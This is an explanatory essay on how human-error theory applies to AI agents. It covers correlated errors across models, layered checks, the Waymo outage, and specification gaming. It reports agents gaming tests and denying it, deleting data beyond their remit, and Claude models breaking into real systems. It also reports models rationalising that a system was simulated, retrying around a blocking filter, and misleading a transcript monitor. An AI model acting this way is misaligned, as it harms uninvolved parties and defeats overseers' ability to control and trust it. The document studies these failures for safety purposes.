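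Disobeying the task's requirements is harder to classify because Reason's categories depend on what the operator intended. If a clerk doesn't follow an instruction, it is a lapse if she forgot it, a mistake if she misread it and a violation if she decided to ignore it, and her manager can ask which it was. For an agent, the evidence of intention is mostly the text it wrote before acting. Models can also produce plausible explanations that have little to do with what went wrong, as Schneier and Sanders point out. Even the 13% in the slip row depends on the assumption that an agent's stated reasoning was its real plan.

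Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a case that shows the problem. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database while a freeze on changes was in force. It then reported that it had done so "without permission". In a person this would look like a violation, but the agent may have lost track of the freeze, or treated it as not applying to the step it was taking. (Agents that break rules in pursuit of a score raise a separate question, which belongs with specification gaming.)

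Wang and colleagues classified 695 public incidents by what broke down between the agent and the people around it. All 12 of their failure types occurred both when the agent worked closely with a person and when it worked largely alone. The two settings differed in what people could do about the failure. For example, Amazon's Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Many of the people affected had never used the agent and had no way to stop it.

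Newer schemes mostly cover agents in general or coding agents, and several separate a bad plan from a bad action, much as Reason did. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has ten types of failure in three groups: reasoning, control of the sequence of steps, and action. *AgentAtlas* (2026) adopts an existing list of nine, including misreading the goal, choosing the wrong tool and misreading a tool's output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes failing to turn a valid plan into the intended commands from misreading the resulting state. It also warns that the pattern of failures in one setting may not hold in another with different tools, review steps and task lengths.

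The largest of these studies suggests that mistakes matter more than slips, at least in coding. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each run and decided the final labels. Most failures began with an "epistemic error", the paper's term for an error in what the agent takes to be true.

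Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half had passed the point after which they never recovered by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign of trouble by about step 16. The delay between the error and the first visible sign fits Reason's view that mistakes are hard to detect. The researchers identified each decisive error knowing that the run had failed, so an observer at step 7 might have seen nothing odd.

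### Errors that vary and errors that recur

A language model normally generates text partly at random, so an agent that starts the same task twice may do it differently. Researchers can therefore run it many times from an identical starting point to see which errors recur. They cannot do this with people, because people remember the first attempt.

Suppose an invoice totals £100. One agent reads the total as £90 on half of its runs and £110 on the other half. A second agent reads it as £90 every time. Each reading is £10 out, so the average squared error is 100 for both agents. But the first agent's average answer is exactly right, and all of its error comes from scatter. The second agent has no scatter, and its average answer is £10 too low. Statisticians write this as

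error = bias² + variance

where bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their own average. The first agent's error is all variance and the second's is all bias.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the split between bias and variance to study how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system with a wrong goal would fail in the same direction each time, which is bias. A "hot mess" would fail in ways that serve no goal, which is variance, and the harm would look more like an industrial accident. They gave models at least 30 attempts at each question. Multiple-choice answers can't be averaged like numbers, so they used a version of the formula that works on probabilities. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that comes from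 variance, from 0 if its errors are perfectly consistent to 1 if they are all inconsistent.

The clearest result was that the variance share rose with the length of the models' work. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose with the amount of reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models used on a question. It also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software.

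Models reason longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was more erratic than the shorter half, though about equally accurate, so an unusually long run looks like a warning sign. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget did not make its attempts more erratic, and slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4.

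The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models on the easy questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. In these models, increasing the size reduced bias much faster than variance.

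### Are larger models really more erratic?

Critics objected to both the measure and the conclusion. A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the result on length. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to reach only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can reach more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

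*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the measure is only the share of a model's error that is random. A nearly perfect model whose few remaining errors are random would score as highly incoherent, while a rock, which always gives the same response, would score as coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the original paper, replied that the nearly perfect model would still be in a much better position, and that simple measurements of how errors change with scale predict future systems better than thought experiments do.

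The most damaging criticism came from a re-analysis of the data. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) worked out how the measure behaves when each run ends in a single letter. Let *r* be the share of runs that give the right answer and *c* the share that give the most common answer. The variance share for a question is then roughly (1 − *c*) / (1 − *r*). If the most common answer is the right one, *c* equals *r* and the variance share is 1, however rarely the model gives a different answer. They demonstrated this by running invented votes through the original code.

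| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 votes | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 vote | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 votes | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 votes | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score for incoherence, a higher score than a model that guesses at random. Larger models are right more often, so their score can rise even while their answers contradict each other less.

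Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same kind of data, such as how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right. On both the hardest fifth of MMLU and GPQA, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3). These results make it doubtful that larger models are more erratic. The re-analysis dealt with model size, so the finding on length still stands as a correlation.

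Graham and colleagues also tested 16 newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, by asking each one 175 short, clear questions, 20 times per question. Another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time. The 16 models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, so they almost never contradicted themselves.

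The researchers chose questions with clear-cut or high-stakes answers, so the result does not show that the same models stay steady over hours of work as agents. Training can also undo this steadiness. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions per question.

### Five runs and a vote

Whether errors vary or recur matters in practice because errors that vary have a simple remedy. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on every invoice, and its errors on separate runs are independent. The majority answer from five runs on an invoice is right if at least three of the runs are right.

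- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- All five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

The total is 0.942, so voting raises the agent's accuracy from 80% to about 94%. With nine runs, accuracy would reach 98%. Hägele and colleagues tested a related method on o4-mini by averaging the probabilities from up to 32 attempts at each GPQA question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, as theory predicts, and the bias did not change.

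A second agent is also right 80% of the time, but its errors are consistent. It always reads four invoices out of five correctly. On the fifth, which comes from a supplier with an unusual layout, it always reads the total before tax as the amount due. Five runs on that invoice give the same wrong answer, so voting leaves the agent's accuracy at 80%. An overseer who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will be as confident in that wrong answer as in the correct ones.

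Voting can also reduce accuracy, because it reinforces whatever the agent usually does. If an agent reads a certain kind of invoice correctly on only 40% of its runs, and makes the same error on the rest, the majority vote of five runs is right only 32% of the time. A buyer cannot tell from a single accuracy figure whether their agent repeats the same error, but they can find out by running it several times on a sample of invoices with known totals.

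Errors that vary from run to run resemble slips, because repeating the task can expose them. A person who mistypes a figure will usually get it right on a second try, so comparing two independent entries will reveal the error. Errors that recur are more like mistakes. Someone who misunderstands a tax rule will apply it wrongly again when checking their own work, just as Studdiford and Lupyan's participants repeated their answers.

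Some mistakes by AI agents resemble human slips, though more in how they can be caught than in what causes them. An agent may choose a bad plan in one run out of five and carry it out perfectly. This is a mistake by Reason's definition, but a vote across the runs can catch it because the other four start afresh and don't adopt the bad plan. A person who has settled on a wrong plan can't start again with no memory of it. Some of the errors that are hardest to catch in people are therefore easy to catch in agents, provided they don't recur across runs.

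The remedy also depends on when the vote takes place. Hägele and colleagues note that combining many attempts is impractical when an agent acts in the world, because nobody can usually reset the world between attempts. If five runs each propose which database records to delete, a program can compare the proposals before anything happens. If one run has already deleted the records, comparing its choice with the other four can no longer prevent a mistaken deletion.

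The check on recurring errors has to come from outside the agent, whether from a known answer, a rule in the accounting software, or a person who sees the task differently. The operators in the nuclear emergencies that Woods and colleagues studied also depended on fresh viewpoints. A second AI model might provide a fresh viewpoint, but only if it does not make the same errors as the first.

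## Do layers of protection still work when every copy makes the same mistake?

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. The Swiss cheese model therefore assumes that checkers err independently, which is roughly true of people. AI checkers may be copies of one program, or different programs that learned from much of the same text, so they may miss the same errors.

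### Three checks and a shared cause

Suppose a company runs three checks on every payment, and each check misses one wrong payment in ten. If the misses are independent, one wrong payment in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a cause that all three share, such as an invoice layout that every check misreads. These shared misses alone let two wrong payments in every 100 past all three checks. Each check's other eight misses in every 100 are still independent, so the total is about 0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, or one in 49. That is about 20 times the rate we would expect if all the misses were independent.

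| Number of checks | Wrong payments that get through, per 10,000, if misses are independent | The same, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 264 |
| 3 | 10 | 205 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 200 |

However many checks of this kind the company adds, at least 200 of every 10,000 wrong payments will get through. Reliability engineers use this calculation, the beta-factor model, for backup equipment, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI reviewers. If the company instead pairs one of these checks with a single check that shares no causes of error with it, only 100 in 10,000 get through (0.1 × 0.1). According to the paper, this figure is optimistic because even reviewers with nothing in common tend to miss the same hard cases.

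### How often different models make the same error

Running the same model again gives the least independence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the test. The errors of two different models had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60, so changing the model reduced the correlation but did not remove it.

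Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Good models agree on many right answers, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong. In a dataset of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

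*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The study compared each model with models of similar ability from other developers.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as to models. Some answers marked wrong may also be correct because the answer key is mistaken. Such cases would make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent errors, which could explain part of the trend with accuracy.

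Shared errors make voting among models less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes is

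*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.12). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6 (1 / 0.39). Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

People are not fully independent either. On Kohli's three datasets, the equivalent figure was 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research on other questions.

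### One model reviewing another's work

A reviewer is likely to approve an error it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each marker overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it counted wrong answers as right when it would have given the same ones. It also underrated better models, because it marked down correct answers to questions it got wrong.

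Goel and colleagues found that reviewing models favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine reviewing models showed this bias, even after they adjusted for the accuracy of the models under review.

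Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI review on 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session with no memory of the writing, found 43% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57%.

Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill at reviewing rather than from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work. The second model therefore needs to be good at reviewing as well as different. Even the mixed pair missed more than two in five errors.

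### When a whole fleet meets the same problem

Copies of one program also make the same error in many places at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. If they get stuck for unrelated reasons, the company has about one stuck car a day, which a single tow truck can handle. If they all get stuck for the same reason, the company has no stuck cars on most days, but on average one day in 1,000 it has 1,000 of them, far too many for one truck. The average rate per mile is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether one truck is enough.

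Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. When a car's software is unsure, it asks remote assistance staff for confirmation and waits. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

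Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had few problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual volume, and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them caused by ordinary traffic. In over 96% of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

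In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) interviews a passenger whose car stopped at a crowded intersection a minute from his home. He tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself.

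Asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution for any single car. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The cars all shared the remote staff as a backup, which works only if they need help at different times. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many cars it has for each remote worker. Human drivers faced the same dark traffic signals and also jammed the streets, but they did not have to wait in one queue for permission to move. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to clear if staff treat each car separately.

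Waymo has since built an alert for sudden rises in requests. It also said at a hearing that it can now notify the whole fleet of an outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to send requests, as Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The notification covers power cuts but not other conditions that affect many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymos stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and had to be towed. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

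### The advantage of identical operators

Errors that many copies share are easier to find and study. Software engineers have used separately written programs as a form of backup since the 1970s, but these programs can share errors too. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program without consulting each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

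Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screen. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

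Most of the faulty programs went wrong on the same two of the 15 conditions in the specification. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. A tester who finds this error in one program can check the others for it.

The advantage is even greater with exact copies. Uber could replay the Tempe crash in simulation, which nobody can do with a driver's glance at a phone. One repair can also reach every car in a fleet.

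Someone still has to find the error before it does much harm, and testing can miss a rare one. The initial screen in Ron and colleagues' study used 200 random inputs. An error that appears on 400 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of going undetected in such a screen. Of the 48 programs that passed, 21 failed at least once in the full test.

### What restores independence

Using different models helps, but less than you might expect from the number of models. Ron and colleagues combined their 48 programs into every possible group of three and took a majority vote within each group. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, and groups of three on 131. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. When two members of a group shared the circle error, the majority vote kept it.

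Whether two models share a developer is a poor guide to whether they will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor in the ordinary writing of 38 models. They ran pairs of models' answers through a file compressor, which saves more space when two texts share patterns, and corrected for how often each character appeared. They then compared the pairs' errors on ten separate tests. Shared errors beyond those expected by chance were 48% lower among the most different fifth of pairs than among the most similar pairs. Similarity in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way produces a better panel.

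Testing cannot establish that two programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare, as in aircraft controls. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that neither experiment nor argument can justify assuming independence. A company that multiplies two small failure rates to get a tiny one is therefore relying on an assumption it cannot check.

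Fixed rules can provide more independence because they need not involve a model. A rule that blocks any payment without a matching purchase order compares the invoice with a record that the agent did not write, so the rule is unaffected if the agent misreads the invoice. Ron and colleagues' initial screen was a fixed check of this sort, and it rejected 21 of the 69 attempts. But 17 of those 21 had produced no usable program or crashed at once, and subtler errors got through. A rule can also make the same mistake as the operator if both are based on the same unclear instructions. Some of the agents' errors came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles, and a rule based on the same passage could repeat them.

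Physical limits depend least on why an error happened. The best evidence comes from the Therac radiation machines. The older Therac-20 had a software fault related to one that caused overdoses on the Therac-25, but separate hardware circuits shut off its beam, and staff noticed only blown fuses. The Therac-25's designers left those circuits out and relied on software. For an AI agent that pays invoices, the nearest equivalent is an account that holds only £5,000 and has no overdraft. Every copy of the agent may misread the same invoice, but together they cannot lose more than the account contains.

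## Is specification gaming a kind of human error?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of a goal or score in a way its designers did not want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns it in training. A good check will catch an ordinary failure, such as misreading an invoice, but an agent that games its specification has passed the check. Reason's terms for plans that fail therefore fit gaming poorly.

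### How a score can teach it

A programmer asks an agent to write a function that calculates a parcel's postage from its weight. Three automatic tests check that it returns £4 for a 1 kg parcel, £9 for a 5 kg parcel and £21 for a 20 kg parcel. The agent can pass the tests by studying the postal tariff and programming it. It can also pass them with a useless function that returns those three prices for those three weights and nothing for any other.

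Developers train agents on tasks like this with reinforcement learning, which works in a loop:

1. The model attempts the task many times, in different ways.
2. An automatic grader scores each attempt. Here an attempt scores 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that attempts like those that scored 1 become more likely.
4. The adjusted model attempts the task again.

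The third step reinforces both kinds of passing attempt, because the grader gave both a 1. Suppose the tariff is complicated, so honest attempts pass 10% of the time, while attempts that copy the test answers pass 90% of the time. Suppose also that the model initially copies in one attempt out of 100. If each round makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of copying rise ninefold per round.

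| Round of training | Attempts that copy the answers | Attempts that pass | Attempts that produce a working function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 11% | 9.9% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% | 0.1% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate sees steady improvement, while the agent has almost stopped writing functions that work. Real training moves in smaller steps, and developers try to find and repair tasks like this one, so the speed here is only illustrative. The model also has to try the shortcut by chance at least once, since training can't reinforce an approach that the model never tries.

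### Learning a trick or learning the grader

The postage agent could learn a narrow trick, such as copying the expected answers, or a broader tendency to work out what the grader checks and supply that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the broader tendency reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the task showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request and tried to satisfy the grader.

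Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a faithful one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which, for example, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code in the style its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader. They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party.

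They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a single capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Later snapshots sided more with the grader. When the documents presented a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, behaviour changed much less between snapshots.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

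| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty earned the reward, so an ordinary honesty test might have rated it well. The trend was strong on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two, and the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

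Training on narrow tricks also seems to encourage the broader tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In the same comparison on another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift increased by less, from 2 points to 15.

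### How often agents do it

The largest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

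*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, assigned to free space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

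Specification gaming varies too much between models to be an unavoidable feature of AI agents. Like any such test, the tracker can only count cheats that a reviewer recognises. The US standards agency NIST cautioned that its own counts reflect what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model.

Researchers have two ways to make specification gaming easier to recognize. One is to plant detectable shortcuts in tasks, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does, so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. The other is to set tasks that nobody can complete legitimately, so that any success must involve breaking a rule. Anthropic built tests of this second kind after several of its Claude models had broken into real systems. The agent had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network, and the only solution lay outside the permitted area.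 Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

The rates in Anthropic's test are far higher than those in Gray Swan's, partly because Anthropic's test used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often agents encounter impossible tasks in ordinary use, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting harm.

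User complaints suggest a different mix of problems. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking. But nobody verified the reports, and users are more likely to notice an agent that does too much than one that quietly games a test.

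### Comparing it with a violation

When the postage agent copies the test answers, it writes the code it set out to write, so it has not made a slip. It has not left out a step either. If its aim was to pass the tests, its plan was good and achieved that aim, so it has not made a mistake in its own terms. The developer did make a mistake, because they planned to reward working code and carried out the plan, but it rewarded something else.

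Specification gaming is closer to a violation than to an error, because violations are deliberate. Reason separated violations from errors because he thought they had different causes. Errors come mostly from problems with information, and better information can reduce them. Violations come from motives and social norms, so an organisation has to change attitudes, supervision and culture to reduce them. For example, a driver who knows the limit is 30 might do 45 because he is late for work and has seen everyone else do it.

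Something like a social norm develops among agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see what their teammates had submitted. When they learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

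The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. New employees similarly learn from colleagues which rules matter.

Specification gaming differs from a human violation in several ways, each of which affects the remedy. For example, disapproval had little effect on Vaid's agents. Most copied a cheat even when its label said it had been rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. People usually become more careful after seeing a colleague get caught. For these agents, seeing the cheat seems to have mattered more than knowing it had been rejected, although Vaid's experiments included no people for comparison.

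The motives also have different origins. Road authorities did not create the driver's wish to get to work on time, and can only make speeding harder or costlier. An agent's drive for a high score comes from training, which the developer designed. The developer can therefore change the motive itself, although Højmark and colleagues' results suggest it is hard to check whether the change has worked.

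A violation also requires a rule, and nobody told the postage agent not to copy the test answers. Stating the rule reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no rule against cheating and 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

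Under those strict instructions, agents that still cheated shifted from searching the web for published answers to probing the testing system. Four models cheated more often than they had with no rule, but this may be chance, because each model tried each task only once per set of instructions.

Agents do resemble people who break rules in that they sometimes hide what they did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models in a British government test would not admit to cheating when asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception.

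### Four tests that reached real companies

Four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 show how flaws in a test can combine with a model's bad behaviour. Each began as a security exercise, built by an outside firm, in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on which systems the model could attack.

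| Model | What it did to real systems | What stopped it when Anthropic reran parts of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public repository, then got into a security company's database | A plain statement that the system was live, or a reminder of the limits just before it acted |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Permission to abandon the task |
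| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered users' records at a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | A note that access was prohibited |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an unrelated party's machine and read personal information | No reruns |

The exercises had several latent conditions besides the open connection. The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried seven more times before the session ended.

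These flaws suggest the ordinary repairs that error-tolerant design recommends, such as making the safe action the easy one. This often works with people, and it worked here. When Anthropic gave the research model a working exit and promised no penalty for using it, the model abandoned the task every time within four steps of losing its target.

Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour looks most like a mistake, because better information about permission was enough to correct it. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged for it to take part. In the reruns, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model read pages without changing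 anything. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three incidents, which the company then considered closer to operational failures. Anthropic revised this view in September, mainly because of Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated its results that way in only 1% of its steps.

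Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the harmful software, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It stopped using that route only when a line of text stated outright that the system was live, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

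This conduct falls between a mistake and a violation. An operator who sincerely misreads a situation should change course as the evidence improves, but Mythos 5 mostly changed only what it wrote, not what it did. Yet it stopped when told that the system was live, which an operator who had knowingly decided to break the rules would not have done. Anthropic describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. People also explain away evidence that would force them to drop a plan, and Reason's categories don't handle that case well either. Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal state gave only weak evidence about what it believed.

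### Can barriers hold against an agent that looks for gaps?

Some of these results support a pessimistic view of error-tolerant design. Its safeguards are designed for operators who run into them by accident, but an agent under pressure to reach a goal may treat a safeguard as another obstacle. A barrier that stops 99% of attempts is excellent against a slip, which happens once. But if an agent makes 100 different attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

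Anthropic's replays contain some behaviour of this kind. Its coding product has a filter that checks proposed actions before they happen, and Anthropic estimated that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. After a denial, the model often tried a similar action by another route and was denied again. Its variations were simple, so Anthropic expects that the filter would have kept blocking them. The filter would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, because they looked like a normal security exercise.

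A safeguard that reveals errors did worse. Anthropic uses a second AI model to review agents' transcripts afterwards, and this reviewer flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the agent's written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%. The reviewer had accepted the agent's claim that everything was a simulation. A human supervisor can also be persuaded by an operator's explanation, but removing the explanation from the record is an easy fix.
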